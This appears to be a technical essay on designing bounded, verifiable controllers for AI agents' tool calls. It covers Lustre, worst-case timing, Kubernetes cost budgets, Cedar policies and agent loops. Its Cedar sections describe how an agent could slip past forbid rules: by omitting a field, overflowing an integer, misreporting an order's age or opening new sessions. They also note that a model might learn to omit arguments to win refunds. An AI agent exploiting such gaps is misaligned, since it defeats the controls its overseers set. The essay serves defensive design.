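*RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) describes such a monitor for autonomous aircraft. The analysis used only the specification to determine the minimum hardware the monitor needed to run safely. The paper also reports formal guarantees that the monitor would not fail during a flight, and the engineers connected it so that it could not interfere with the systems it observed. A controller for an AI agent has to interfere with the agent's actions, so a shop that used RTLola would need to hold each refund until the monitor had checked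 it.

### What doesn't fit in a cycle

*Le Langage Scade 6 pour les systèmes embarqués* (Pagano, 2013) lists two restrictions that come with bounded memory and time. A program can't use dynamic allocation, which means it can't request more memory as it runs, and it can't use recursion. These restrictions do little to limit a flight controller with a fixed number of sensors, but they limit the refund controller more.

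The controller's list of refunded orders grows with every refund, so a Lustre program can't hold it. An array of 1,000 order numbers, once full, would have to drop the oldest to add another, and an agent could then get a second refund on the dropped order. The shop could instead keep the list in its database and give the controller a yes-or-no input for whether the order has already been refunded. The controller would stay bounded, but the rule against double refunds would then depend on the database being correct and up to date.

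The controller can't wait for the database within a cycle either. It has to send the query in one cycle, answer "pending", and use the reply in a later cycle. If other proposals arrive in the meantime, it needs a queue of fixed size. The programmer has to decide in advance what happens when the queue is full, and for refunds the safe choice is to refuse or escalate.

Long computations can be spread over several cycles in the same way. To find the first purchase in a chain of replacement orders, the controller could follow one link per cycle. Each cycle would be short, but if two orders replaced each other, the controller would answer "pending" forever without exceeding any limit on a single cycle. The language bounds the cycle, and the decision may take any number of cycles. A step counter solves this here too:

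```
left = 10 -> if new_request then 10 else pre(left) - 1;
```

If `left` reaches zero before the chain ends, the controller returns `cannot_decide`. The shop therefore knows the maximum number of cycles it can take to follow a chain and the maximum amount of work in each cycle.

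## Bounding the time, memory and cost of a cycle

Lustre and SCADE limit the work in each cycle by leaving out the features that could make it long. Ordinary languages keep those features, so a team that uses one has to limit the work some other way. Proving that every decision ends isn't enough, because a decision can end and still take too long. The shop's hour-long fraud rule always ends, and so did every run of the rule that cut off most of Cloudflare's traffic on 2 July 2019.

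### The Cloudflare outage of 2 July 2019

Cloudflare's web application firewall checks requests to its customers' websites against a list of rules and blocks those that look like attacks. At 13:42 UTC on July 2, 2019, an engineer deployed a change to the rules for one type of attack. The new rule was in a trial mode that blocks nothing, but the servers still had to run it. The first alert went out three minutes later. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) reports that processors handling web traffic worldwide were running at nearly 100% and that Cloudflare lost 80% of its traffic. Engineers switched the whole firewall off at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal two minutes later.

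The rule contained a regular expression, which is a pattern that describes a set of strings. The costly part of it comes down to this:

```
.*.*=.*
```

Each `.*` matches any number of characters, so the pattern means "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". Cloudflare's matching engine used backtracking, which means it tried one way of dividing the text between the wildcards and, if that failed, went back and tried another. Matching `x=x` took 23 steps, and with 20 x's after the equals sign it took 555. For a string of 20 x's with no equals sign, the engine took 4,067 steps to find that there was no match. A finite string can be divided in only finitely many ways, so the search always ends, but the number of steps grows much faster than the length of the string.

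Some weeks earlier, engineers rewriting the firewall to use less processor time had mistakenly removed its protection against patterns that used too much. The test suite ran a huge collection of requests through the rules to check that they blocked the right ones, but it didn't check for excessive processor use. The tests took no longer than usual with the new rule, so nobody had any warning.

Cloudflare restored the protection, inspected all 3,868 managed rules by hand, and set out to replace the matching engine with either RE2 or the one used in Rust, both of which guarantee a limit on running time. Their method comes from a 1968 paper by Ken Thompson. The engine keeps a list of every position in the pattern that the text so far could have led to, and updates the list after each character. The pattern above has five positions, so a string of 20 characters needs at most 100 position updates.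 In general, the work is at most proportional to the length of the pattern times the length of the text. If the text has a maximum length, an engineer can calculate the limit on the work before the rule runs.

### Worst-case execution time

The worst-case execution time of a program is the longest it can take to run on a particular processor. *LLTA* (Hölscher, Heider and Chen, 2026) presents an open-source tool that uses the standard method to calculate an upper bound on this time for two cheap microcontrollers. The tool divides the program into basic blocks, which are sequences of instructions that the processor can enter only at the top and leave only at the bottom. It then calculates how long each block can take, followed by how often each block can run.

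Suppose a refund request can list up to 20 items, and the controller adds up their prices, with some extra work for discounted ones. The costs here are in clock cycles of the processor, which have nothing to do with the cycles of the controller's loop:

```
block                            cost   next block
A   start                         20    B
B   are any items left?            5    C if so, otherwise E
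C   add the item's price          30    D if discounted, otherwise B
D   subtract the discount         80    B
E   return the total              10
```

There are more than two million paths through this code, because each item may or may not have a discount. The method avoids listing them by treating the number of times each block runs as an unknown. If a to e are these numbers, the layout of the program gives

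a = 1, e = 1, b = 1 + c, d ≤ c, c ≤ 20

The third equation holds because the processor reaches B once from A and once after each item. A solver then looks for the values that make the total cost as large as possible:

20a + 5b + 30c + 80d + 10e

The maximum is at b = 21 and c = d = 20, where the total is 20 + 105 + 600 + 1,600 + 10 = 2,335 clock cycles. On a 160 MHz processor, this takes about 15 microseconds. If the blocks were measured in dollars per model call instead of clock cycles, the same calculation would give a spending limit.

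Extra facts about the program can lower the bound. If an earlier check sends any request with more than three discounted items to staff, the programmer can add d ≤ 3, and the bound falls to 975. Without c ≤ 20, the total would have no bound. LLTA gets such limits from the compiler for simple counted loops and relies on the programmer to state the rest.

The starting value of a single-number measure can also serve as the limit, as in the loop that reads a customer's correspondence. *CrossCheck II* (Dall'Olio, 2026) describes a plugin for the C compiler Clang that searches for such measures. The plugin blocks compilation of a function marked as real-time if it can't find a limit for one of the function's loops, or if the function allocates memory as it runs.

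The plugin also allows for interrupts, which make the processor drop what it is doing and handle something else, such as data arriving from the network. If the decision costs C, and an interrupt costs c and comes at most once every T clock cycles, the decision finishes within the smallest R that satisfies

C + c × ⌈R/T⌉ ≤ R

R appears on both sides because a longer decision leaves time for more interrupts, which lengthen it further. The brackets mean rounding up. With C = 2,335, c = 200 and T = 1,000, three interrupts fit, and R is 2,935.

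### What caches do to the bound

It is hard to determine how long a block takes because a processor can take different amounts of time to run the same instruction. One reason is the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used instructions. On the ESP32-C6, one of the two chips that LLTA supports, most simple instructions take one clock cycle, but fetching code that isn't in the cache takes 347 cycles, which is longer than any block in the example takes.

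If the cache starts empty and each of the five blocks fills one cache line (the unit in which the cache loads code), each block loads once and then stays in the cache. The five loads take 1,735 clock cycles, so the true worst case is 4,070 cycles.

A sound analysis has to prove this, and it may count a block as cached only if the block is in the cache on every path to it. If the analysis considers each block once, it can't count B or C as cached, because they are missing the first time round the loop. It therefore counts a load for each of the 63 block runs and gets 24,196.

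LLTA improves on this by treating the first pass through a loop separately from the later ones, so it counts only one load each for B and C. But if all the earlier items were full price, D's code has not yet been loaded, and the analysis can't rule this out in any pass. It therefore counts 20 loads of D, although only the first can really happen. The bound is 10,663, about 2.6 times the true worst case.

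### Credit stored in a queue

Adding up worst cases can also give too high a total when there is no cache. Suppose the controller keeps waiting proposals in a queue made of two lists, `in` and `out`. It adds each new proposal to the front of `in` and takes the next one to decide from the front of `out`. When `out` is empty, it moves all the proposals from `in` to `out` one at a time, which reverses their order and puts the oldest at the front.

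If adding, moving and removing a proposal each take one step, then a removal can take 101 steps when 100 proposals are waiting in `in`. Counting 101 steps for every removal gives 100 + 100 × 101 = 10,200 steps to add 100 proposals and remove them all. This overestimates the total because each proposal moves across only once.

Amortised analysis, which Robert Tarjan put into general form in 1985, charges for the move in advance. Each arriving proposal pays for two steps. One pays for adding it to the list, and the other stays with the proposal as credit, to be spent when it moves. With three proposals:

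```
operation     steps taken   steps charged   credit left
add p1             1              2              1
add p2             1              2              2
add p3             1              2              3
remove p1          4              1              0
remove p2          1              1              0
remove p3          1              1              0
total              9              9
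```

As long as the credit never falls below zero, the total charge is at least the number of steps performed. Handling 100 proposals therefore takes at most 300 steps instead of 10,200.

In 2003 Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost showed how a verifier could find the credit for memory automatically. The type of a list records how much credit each element carries, and a solver for linear inequalities calculates the amounts. When the program frees memory, the analysis returns the credit, so the result limits how much memory the program uses at once rather than the total it allocates.

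The amortised bound of 300 is good for estimating the shop's computing bill for a day, but useless for setting a deadline on a single answer. The first removal still took four steps, and with 100 proposals waiting it would take 101, all in the same cycle of the controller. To set a deadline, the shop would have to cap the queue at 100 and allow for 101 steps in every cycle.

Within a single decision only the total matters, and amortised analysis can lower the bound on it. If a rule compares each of five items with the ones after it, it makes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 comparisons, while multiplying five passes by the longest pass gives 20. Dall'Olio's plugin has an amortised rule for loops like this, which lowered the bound for one benchmark program from 4,907 cost units to 3,474.

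The rule doesn't cover recursion. A merge sort sorts each half of a list and then merges the halves. For a list of 256 numbers, the plugin counts each of the 511 calls as merging all 256, for a total of 130,816 numbers merged. The algorithm actually merges 256 numbers in each of eight rounds, for a total of 2,048.

### Cost budgets in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs programs across large groups of machines. Before accepting a rule, it calculates how much computation the rule could require. Its API server accepts or rejects each request to change the system, much as a controller does. People who add new kinds of resource to Kubernetes can attach validation rules written in the Common Expression Language (CEL). CEL is deliberately unable to express an endless loop, but a slow rule could still delay everyone else's requests because the rules run inside the API server.

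Kubernetes measures the work in cost units, which depend only on the rule and the data, not on how fast or busy the machine is. A comparison counts as 1 unit, and writing out a list counts as at least 40. A regular expression counts as its length times the length of the text, which is the limit RE2 guarantees. A rule like the one that brought down Cloudflare's firewall would be within Kubernetes's cost limit.

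When somebody installs a rule, the data it will check doesn't exist yet, so the server has to assume the worst case. For a rule that goes through a list, the server multiplies the computation per element by the list's greatest possible length. Kubernetes' design document *KEP-2876* derives this length from the 3 MB limit on requests. The smallest possible element, such as a 0 and the comma after it, takes two bytes, so a list can have at most about 1.57 million elements.

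The server rejects the rule if the estimate is over budget. In the 2024 version of the code, Kubernetes allowed 10 million units for a single rule and 100 million for all the rules in a resource definition. The next table gives simplified estimates for two rules on a list of small numbers, at 3 units per check:

| Declared maximum length | Check each element | Check every element against every other |
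|---|---|---|
| none | 4.7 million, accepted | 7.4 trillion, rejected |
| 1,000 | 3,000, accepted | 3 million, accepted |
| 25 | 75, accepted | 1,875, accepted |

As Google (2023) explained, a rule usually exceeds the limit only if its work grows at least with the square of the length of an unlimited list. The usual remedy is to declare a maximum length. In an example from the Kubernetes documentation, a rule searches every string in a list for a phrase. The server rejects the rule for exceeding the budget by a factor of more than 100, because neither the list nor the strings have a maximum length. The server accepts the same rule when the list is limited to 25 strings of at most 10 characters each.

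A declared maximum list length is safer than a loop limit that a programmer writes in a comment for an analyser. The server refuses any longer list, so the estimate can't depend on a limit that the input exceeds.

The designers considered requiring rule authors to declare a maximum size for everything their rules iterate over. They decided against it because most lists are short in practice, and tests suggested that a single pass over even the longest list was fast enough. That pass took less than 400 milliseconds, and they multiplied this figure by five for safety.

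Estimates can also be too high. Red Hat, which sells a version of Kubernetes, recorded a bug that made the estimator ignore the declared maximum length of fields that can hold either a number or text. Until developers fixed it, the server could reject harmless rules about these fields.

### Metering during the run

A meter counts a program's work as it runs and stops the program when the count reaches a limit. It doesn't require analyzing the program first, so it can be used on any program, including one that would never end. Ethereum, a blockchain on which users run programs for each other, prices every instruction in a unit called gas, and whoever starts a program sets the most gas it may use. If the gas runs out, Ethereum undoes the program's changes but keeps the fee. The step counter in `original` is a small meter for a single function.

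Kubernetes estimates how much computation its rules will use, and also measures it as they run. Debian's copy of the settings file *config.go*, from a 2025 release, limits each expression to 1 million units, or roughly a tenth of a second. All the expressions that check one resource share a limit of roughly a second.

The limit for a single expression at runtime is lower than the 10 million units allowed at installation, so a rule can pass the estimate and still run out. For example, a rule that checks each element of a list at 3 units per element passes at installation whatever the list's length. If someone then submits a list of 400,000 numbers, which fits within 3 MB, the check needs 1.2 million units and the meter stops it partway.

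The server then has no decision on the request. Admission policies are rules about changes to any kind of resource. *Apply cost constraints to ValidatingAdmissionPolicy*, the GitHub code change that introduced the meter for these policies, treats running out of budget as a policy failure. The policy's author uses the `failurePolicy` setting to choose whether the server then refuses the request or ignores the policy and continues.

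If the meter runs out, the refund controller should return `cannot_decide`. The meter should cover `decide` and nothing after it, because `decide` only reads data and can be stopped halfway without harm. Stopping the controller between paying a refund and recording the order as refunded would let the agent claim the money again. Ethereum avoids this problem by undoing the interrupted code's changes, but a shop can't take back money that has reached a customer's bank.

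A meter also depends on assigning the right number of units to each operation. Some Kubernetes policies ask the server whether a user has permission to do something, and the designers set a deliberately high charge of 350,000 units for each of these checks. A policy with a budget of 10 million units should run out after 28 checks. A developer writing on GitHub found that a policy with 29 stayed within the budget, and traced the fault to the component that calculates how many units a policy uses. The same developer pointed out that even a correct meter would let the policy make 28 resource-intensive checks before stopping it at the last one, wasting all that work. If Kubernetes had estimated the total at installation, it would have rejected the policy before it made any checks.

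The two methods work well together because the estimate catches rules that use too many resources while their author is still writing them, and the meter catches any that the estimate misses. With a meter alone, nobody would find out about such a rule until it ran, while a customer was waiting for a refund.

### How tight the bounds are

Hölscher and colleagues compared LLTA's bounds with the measured running times of a standard set of small programs. On the ESP32-C6, the tool gave 36 bounds that it reported as sound, and none was lower than the measured time. The median bound was a little over twice the measured time. The tightest was 1.1 times the measured time, and the loosest, for a sorting program, was 367 times.

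These ratios overstate how loose the bounds are. Each program ran on only one input, which may have been easy, while the bound has to cover every input. Nobody measured the worst case, so it could lie anywhere between the measured figure and the bound.

LLTA also marks bounds it can't guarantee, usually because the program calls a library routine that the tool can't analyse. It marked eight on the other chip, and the measured time exceeded five of them, so the marks are worth taking seriously. But the tool can't detect an error in its table of instruction times, which came from measurements, and such an error would affect every bound.

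Counting the passes through a loop is easier than predicting its running time. Dall'Olio tested the plugin on 29 programs from a collection that states a maximum number of passes for each loop. The plugin found limits for 142 of the 220 loops, and 131 of those limits matched the stated maximum. Most of the loops it couldn't handle depended on a value with no known range, such as one read from memory. Two older analysers did better on programs from a competition, bounding 288 and 264 out of 553, while the plugin bounded 147.

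The plugin's advantage is that others can check its answers. For 161 of the 165 functions it bounded in those 29 programs, it produced a certificate that a separate checker accepted. The checker has a soundness proof in Lean, so an error in the search for a measure can't lead to a false certificate. Limits written by people are less dependable. Dall'Olio filled in missing limits from the collection's own figures, and two were one lower than the number of passes in an actual run.

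Declared maximums matter as much here as in Kubernetes. Dall'Olio ran the plugin on a signal-processing library with 786 functions, and the plugin could bound only 161 because the input sizes were unknown. It bounded 616 after Dall'Olio assumed that every whole-number input was between 1 and 1,024 and supplied some missing context.

For a car's brakes, a bound that is twice as high as necessary may mean buying a faster processor. The refund shop's bounds can be much less precise. LLTA's bound for the sorting program is the loosest of the 36, but it is still only about 7 milliseconds, which no customer would notice.

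The shop's hardware is more likely to be the difficulty. LLTA works only for chips so simple that it can ignore how instructions overlap, but an online shop probably runs its controller on a rented server with several layers of cache and other customers' programs on the same machine. Proving a limit on clock cycles isn't feasible there. The shop can still prove a limit on the number of steps, measure how long the steps take on a busy day, and leave a wide margin, as the designers of the Kubernetes budgets did with their factor of five.

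## Cedar, a policy language without loops for agents' tool calls

The shop could avoid much of this measuring by writing its refund rules in a language that can't express a long computation. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for rules about who may do what, has no general loops. Since March, all customers of AgentCore, AWS's service for running AI agents, have had access to a controller that uses Cedar, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

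### From a tool call to a decision

An agent on AgentCore reaches its tools through a gateway, which has a list of the tools and their arguments. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains how the service generates a schema from this list. Each tool becomes an action, and each argument becomes a field with a type, such as whole number or text.

Suppose the shop's refund tool takes an order number, an amount in whole dollars and the age of the order in days. The shop writes three rules, here with shortened names:

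```
// amount rule
permit(principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 100 };

// age rule
forbid(principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.order_age > 30 };

// trainee rule
forbid(principal == User::"trainee", action == Action::"refund", resource);
```

A `permit` rule grants permission and a `forbid` rule takes it away. The part in parentheses limits which requests the rule covers, and `when` adds a condition.

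Now the agent proposes an $80 refund on an order that is 42 days old. The gateway turns the call into a request with four parts:

```
principal   User::"support"                   who is calling
action      Action::"refund"                  which tool
resource    Gateway::"shop"                   through which gateway
context     input: amount 80, order_age 42    with which arguments
```

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cedar decides whether to allow a request. Cedar first selects the rules that could apply, using an index of the principals and resources that the rules name. The trainee rule can't apply to a request from `support`, so Cedar leaves it out. It then evaluates each remaining rule separately and keeps those that are true. It allows the request if it has kept at least one `permit` and no `forbid`, and otherwise denies the request.

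| Amount | Order age | Amount rule (permit) | Age rule (forbid) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 12 days | true | false | Allow |
| $80 | 42 days | true | true | Deny |
| $150 | 12 days | false | false | Deny |

The 42-day-old order satisfies both rules, and Cedar denies the refund because a satisfied `forbid` overrides any `permit`. The $150 refund satisfies neither rule, so Cedar denies it by default. The sequence of the rules doesn't matter, because no rule can change anything another rule reads.

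Cedar can only allow or deny a tool call, while the shop's `decide` could also escalate it. To keep escalation, the shop could give the agent a second tool that passes refund requests to staff, and write a separate `permit` policy for that tool.

### What Cedar leaves out

A Cedar condition can compare values, add and subtract them, look for something in a set or group, and combine the results with "and", "or", "not" and "if". Its author can't write a loop, define a recursive function, store a value for later or query a database. The published grammar has no division either, so a Cedar policy can't divide by zero.

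Every condition is therefore a finite expression made of smaller expressions, and Cedar evaluates it by evaluating its parts. This is structural recursion, so evaluation always ends, and rule authors don't have to supply a termination measure.

Cedar is also fast. Cutler and colleagues explain that most operations take constant time and those that go through a set take time proportional to its size. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* claims linear time only "in common cases". A linear bound is weaker than Lustre's fixed limit on each cycle, because the time still depends on the data. AWS's *Limitations* gives a maximum of 10 KB for a policy and 1,000 policies for each policy engine, which limits the number of operations. To bound the time for a whole decision, the shop would also have to limit the length of any list in a request.

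In 2024 Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, compared Cedar with two other open-source policy languages on three sample applications. Cedar was about 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego. These figures are for the versions of that time, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

The restrictions also let a tool answer questions about the rules exactly. The halting problem rules out a perfect verifier for programs in general, but Cedar's conditions are much simpler. The tool can translate them into a logical formula and pass it to an SMT solver, which either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

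For example, suppose a manager adds `&& context.input.amount > 50` to the age rule. The `forbid` then covers fewer refunds, even though an extra condition looks stricter. If the shop checks whether the new rules allow anything the old ones denied, the solver can return a specific request, such as $40 on a 42-day-old order. AWS gives a similar example with bulk discounts, where an edit that seems to tighten a rule lets through an order for 73 limited-edition items.

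AWS also uses the analysis to check rules that a language model has written from an English description. The analysis can detect a rule that no request could satisfy, such as one that requires a customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum. But if the model writes $1,000 where the description has $100, the rule is still consistent, so a person has to read it to catch the mistake.

### Proofs about the model, tests of the code

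*How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a version of Cedar written in Lean, with 1,673 lines of definitions and 5,714 lines of proofs. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues proved that a satisfied `forbid` rule always leads to a denial, that Cedar denies a request unless some `permit` rule is satisfied, and that neither the order of the rules nor duplicates affect the decision. They also proved that selecting rules in advance never changes the decision, and that all of Cedar's functions terminate.

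While working on the termination proof, the Cedar team found that their definition of the validator, the program that checks rules for mistakes, could run forever on some inputs. They thought this bug would have been hard to find by testing. They found three more bugs while trying to prove the validator sound.

However, AWS runs a different version of Cedar, written in Rust, and the proofs don't cover it. The team checks that the two versions agree by running both on randomly generated rules, data and requests and comparing the answers. Each test runs for six hours every day, which for most tests means millions of inputs. Together with related tests of the Rust code alone, this had found 21 bugs by 2024. One was in an outside package for reading IP addresses, which the team replaced. This evidence is strong, but weaker than the theorem for Vélus, which extends to the assembly code. The Lean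 version also has no parser, the component that reads the text of a rule, so only tests cover that part.

The analysis tools can have bugs too. A mistake in translating rules into a formula could make a tool report that two sets of rules are equivalent when they aren't. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) rules out such mistakes in five analyses with proofs in Lean. The analyses check whether a set of rules denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether one set allows everything that another does, whether two sets are equivalent, and whether they have no allowed request in common. If an analysis finds no counterexample, none exists, and any counterexample it reports is real. The proofs assume that the solver is correct and that every user or object mentioned in the rules and requests exists in the data.

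Proof work on the shared components took 505 hours, but the five analyses then took only one working day. On eight sample applications, a typical query took less than a tenth of a second, and the tool found possible mistakes in three of them. For this tool too, AWS runs a Rust version and tests it daily against the Lean version.

### The prohibition that drops out

Suppose the shop makes `order_age` an optional argument, because it has no purchase date for some older orders. The agent then proposes an $80 refund and leaves the age out. When Cedar evaluates the age rule, it has no value to compare with 30, so it raises an error.

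```
amount rule (permit):   80 <= 100         true
age rule (forbid):      (missing) > 30    error
decision:               Allow
```

Cedar applies only the rules that evaluate to true. Here that includes the amount rule but not the age rule, so Cedar allows the refund no matter how old the order is.

Evaluating a single rule can end in an error, so it is a partial function. Cedar makes the overall decision total by treating an error as "not satisfied". A `permit` that errors therefore fails closed, but a `forbid` that errors fails open. The theorems still hold, because their guarantee that a `forbid` blocks the request applies when the rule evaluates to true.

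The fault is especially dangerous when an AI agent fills in the arguments, because nobody has to break into the gateway to exploit it. A customer's message might lead the model to omit the age, or the model might learn that refunds succeed more often without it.

According to Cedar's documentation, the designers considered denying every request on which any rule raises an error. They chose to skip faulty rules instead, because an application with 100 working rules might otherwise suddenly deny everything when a faulty 101st was added. Skipping is still the only mode in the 2026 source code, although the developers debated others, according to a comment there, and the code has a place for adding them. Cedar also reports which rules failed, so the software that called it can overrule the decision. A refund controller that runs Cedar itself should treat any "allow" that comes with an error as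 `cannot_decide`. The shop can check its rules before using them, so a faulty 101st rule is a small risk compared with unlimited refunds on old orders.

### Testing for the missing value

The validator can catch the mistake before the rule is in use. It compares each rule with the schema and rejects any that reads an optional field without first using `has` to test that the field is present. To do this, it tracks where the test has succeeded. Cedar evaluates `B` in `A && B` only if `A` is true, so `B` may read the age if `A` uses `has` to test for it.

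The author now has to write something about the missing case, but can still get it wrong. In this table, `age` stands for `order_age`, and `input` for `context.input`:

| Condition in the age rule | Validator | Decision if the age is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `when { input.age > 30 }` | rejects | Allow, with an error |
| `when { input has age && input.age > 30 }` | accepts | Allow, with no error |
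| `unless { input has age && input.age <= 30 }` | accepts | Deny |

The version with `when` and `has` follows the pattern Cedar's documentation recommends for optional fields. It works well in a `permit`, where a missing value means no permission. In a `forbid`, it leads to the same decision as the faulty rule, and the mistake is harder to notice because it no longer causes an error. The version with `unless` forbids the refund unless the agent has given an age of at most 30 days. The blog One Cloud Please uses this form to repair a rule that should block everyone outside an administrators' network.

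An "if" makes the choice more visible:

```
when { if context.input has order_age
       then context.input.order_age > 30
       else true };
```

The author can't leave out the `else`, and a reviewer can see at once that a missing age leads to a denial.

### Errors that remain after validation

Cedar's documentation lists three kinds of error that a validated rule can still raise. A rule may read a field of a user or object missing from the data. Outside the validator's default strict mode, a rule may also try to convert badly formed text to an IP address or a decimal number. The third kind is integer overflow, where a result is too large for 64 bits.

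Overflow can remove a prohibition just as a missing field can. Suppose the tool has a required `shipping` argument for refunding postage, and the shop adds this rule:

```
forbid(principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount + context.input.shipping > 120 };
```

The agent proposes an amount of $1 and shipping of $9,223,372,036,854,775,807, the largest integer Cedar can represent. Their sum is too large, so Cedar raises an error and skips the rule that adds them. The $1 amount satisfies the amount rule, so Cedar still allows the refund if the order is recent. The daily limit in Lustre, by contrast, overflows without an error.

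If the shop moved the limit into the `permit`, as `amount + shipping <= 120`, the same error would lead to a denial. But every other `permit` for refunds would then need the limit too, which a `forbid` avoids. A better fix is to add a separate `forbid` for `context.input.shipping > 20`. It needs no addition, so it can't overflow, and with the $100 limit on the amount it keeps the total within $120.

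Whether validation happens depends on the product. In Cedar itself, validation is a separate step, which the software that evaluates requests doesn't perform. In Amazon Verified Permissions, another AWS service, customers can set it to `OFF` or `STRICT`, according to AWS's *ValidationSettings*. According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, AgentCore always checks a new rule against the schema. By default, it also analyses the rule together with the existing ones and rejects it if, for example, it is too permissive or has no effect, but customers can turn this analysis off.

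The validator's guarantee holds only for requests that match the schema. If the age arrives as the text "42" instead of a number, a validated rule can still fail. By default, the software that calls Cedar is responsible for preventing this. Changing the schema can also invalidate rules that nobody has edited. The original age rule was valid while `order_age` was required, but became unsafe when the shop made that attribute optional. Cedar's documentation advises customers to review their rules after every schema change.

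### Undefined results in Rego

In Rego, the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent, reading a field that doesn't exist gives "undefined" instead of an error, and a rule whose conditions don't hold is usually undefined as well. If the shop asks for `allow` and no rule makes it true, the answer contains no result, and the calling software has to treat that as a denial. The usual remedy is to add `default allow := false`, which makes `allow` total.

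The default doesn't help when missing data keeps a prohibition from applying. Suppose the shop allows refunds up to $100 that are `not too_old`, and defines `too_old` as an age above 30 days. If the age is missing, `too_old` is undefined. Rego then treats `not too_old` as true and allows the refund. Cedar at least reports an error here, and its validator would have rejected the rule.

### Counting and context

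Rules this simple can't settle every question about an agent's tool calls on their own. Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so it can't count the refunds an agent has already made, and it can't determine whether a customer's complaint is believable. Other software has to supply both answers as data.

The software that calls Cedar can keep a count and include it in the request. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, shows a request that includes the number of calls so far, the hour and the user's role. A rule that compares the count with a limit is still an ordinary Cedar rule that the tools can analyse, but it works correctly only if the count is right.

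In 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier events. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Dogwood translates a condition about the past into an extra field in the request, then fills in that field from a stored history before Cedar evaluates the request. Rules can test whether an event happened within a given period, how often it happened, or what a series of amounts adds up to.

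Dogwood can also solve a problem with the age rule that no presence test can repair. The age comes from the agent, which could simply claim that a two-year-old order is five days old. The shop could instead have its order-lookup tool report whether an order is refundable, and replace the amount rule with this one, adapted from an example in AWS's *Temporal policies*:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
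when { context.input.amount <= 100 }
when temporal {
    formerly within 1h Action::"lookup_order"::response{
        input.order: context.input.order,
        output.refundable: true
    }
};
```

The gateway itself recorded the lookup tool's answer, so the agent can't invent it. If the agent never looked up the order, the `permit` doesn't apply, so the refund is denied.

The extension loses some of Cedar's advantages. The gateway has to store a history, and evaluation can take longer as the history grows. Cedar's analysis tools don't work on conditions about the past, and InfoQ reports that this is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language.

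Counting is also easy to get wrong when an agent makes several calls at once. In AWS's example, a rule limits transfers to a total of $5,000, and three transfers of $2,000 arrive together. None has completed when the rule is checked, so a rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, while one that adds up requests denies the third. The shop's controller avoided this problem because it handled one proposal per cycle and updated its state before reading the next.

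AgentCore keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. A limit of $250 a day would therefore become $250 per session, and an agent whose software opened a new session for every chat could exceed the daily limit. Changing a rule about the past also ends the current sessions. New sessions start with an empty history, so an agent that had used up its limit could spend again. To enforce a daily limit, the shop has to keep the total in its own database, where a new session can't reset it.

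AgentCore can call other services to judge content. Guardrails, for example, scores a text for signs of an attack on the model, and a rule compares the score with a threshold. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes combining such scores with ordinary conditions in a single rule. The shop should use these scores only in rules that forbid a tool call, for the same reason that it lets a model change an allow to a deny but never the reverse.

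## Unbounded loops in agent programs, and bounds proved before a run

Cedar and the shop's `decide` both handle one proposal at a time. If the agent responds to every denial by proposing the same refund in new words, the controller will promptly and correctly deny each proposal, but the exchange can go on forever. The denials cost almost nothing, but the shop pays for a model call before each one.

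The program that runs the agent creates the loop. It calls the model, carries out the tool call the model proposes if the controller allows it, adds the result to the conversation, and calls the model again. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and found that 42 used this kind of loop. Most agent frameworks let the programmer cap the number of passes, but programmers can forget the cap, switch it off or put it on the wrong loop.

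### A loop that only the model can end

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, define an infinite agentic loop as a path through an agent program that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents without an effective limit. One of their examples comes from an open-source project called bisheng. Simplified, the code is:

```
finish = none
while finish = none or finish = "tool_calls":
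    reply  = ask_model(messages)
    finish = reply.finish_reason
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        if call.name = "$web_search" then
            add reply and call.arguments to messages
        else break
return reply
```

Each reply includes the reason the model stopped writing, and the loop continues as long as that reason is `tool_calls`, which means the model has requested a tool. Every web search makes `messages` longer, so the next model call costs more. The `break` exits only the inner `for` loop, so if the first tool in a reply is anything other than a web search, the program adds nothing to `messages` and sends the model the same input again.

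The loop ends when the model stops calling tools, which it usually does. But no value in this code decreases with each pass, so there is nothing to use as a termination measure, and nobody can prove when a language model will produce a particular output. Text from outsiders, such as a customer's message or a web page the agent reads, might also keep the model searching, at the shop's expense.

A program can safely let the model choose when to exit a loop if a cap also limits that loop. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe an open-source program for running agents, published by DeepSeek in August 2026, in which the agent itself declares that its task is complete. The declaration may be wrong, but the program also limits the number of rounds, so the run doesn't need the declaration in order to end.

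### Searching a program for loops without a limit

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a tool that searches Python code for these loops without running the code. Many of the loops don't use the word `while`. In LangGraph, a framework in which programmers describe an agent as a graph of steps, two lines of code that each connect one step to another can create a loop. In AutoGen, the loop may be a conversation between two agents that the framework keeps going. IAL-Scan uses a description of how eight such frameworks behave to translate each project into the same kinds of facts about what repeats, what costs money, what grows, and what might stop the repetition.

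From these facts the tool draws a graph of what can run after what. For the bisheng code, the important part is a circle:

```
loop -> model call -> add to messages -> loop
```

IAL-Scan finds every group of nodes in which a path leads from each node to all the others, since these are where a program can loop. It checks exits and limits only after this search. For each group, it identifies what determines whether the loop continues, such as a counter, a tool's result, an error or the model's output. Then it looks for a limit that covers the whole loop.

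A limit in the wrong place doesn't count. Suppose the shop allows its agent 10 turns per reply, and a second model reviews the replies:

```
repeat
    reply = run_agent(request, max_turns = 10)
until reviewer_approves(reply)
```

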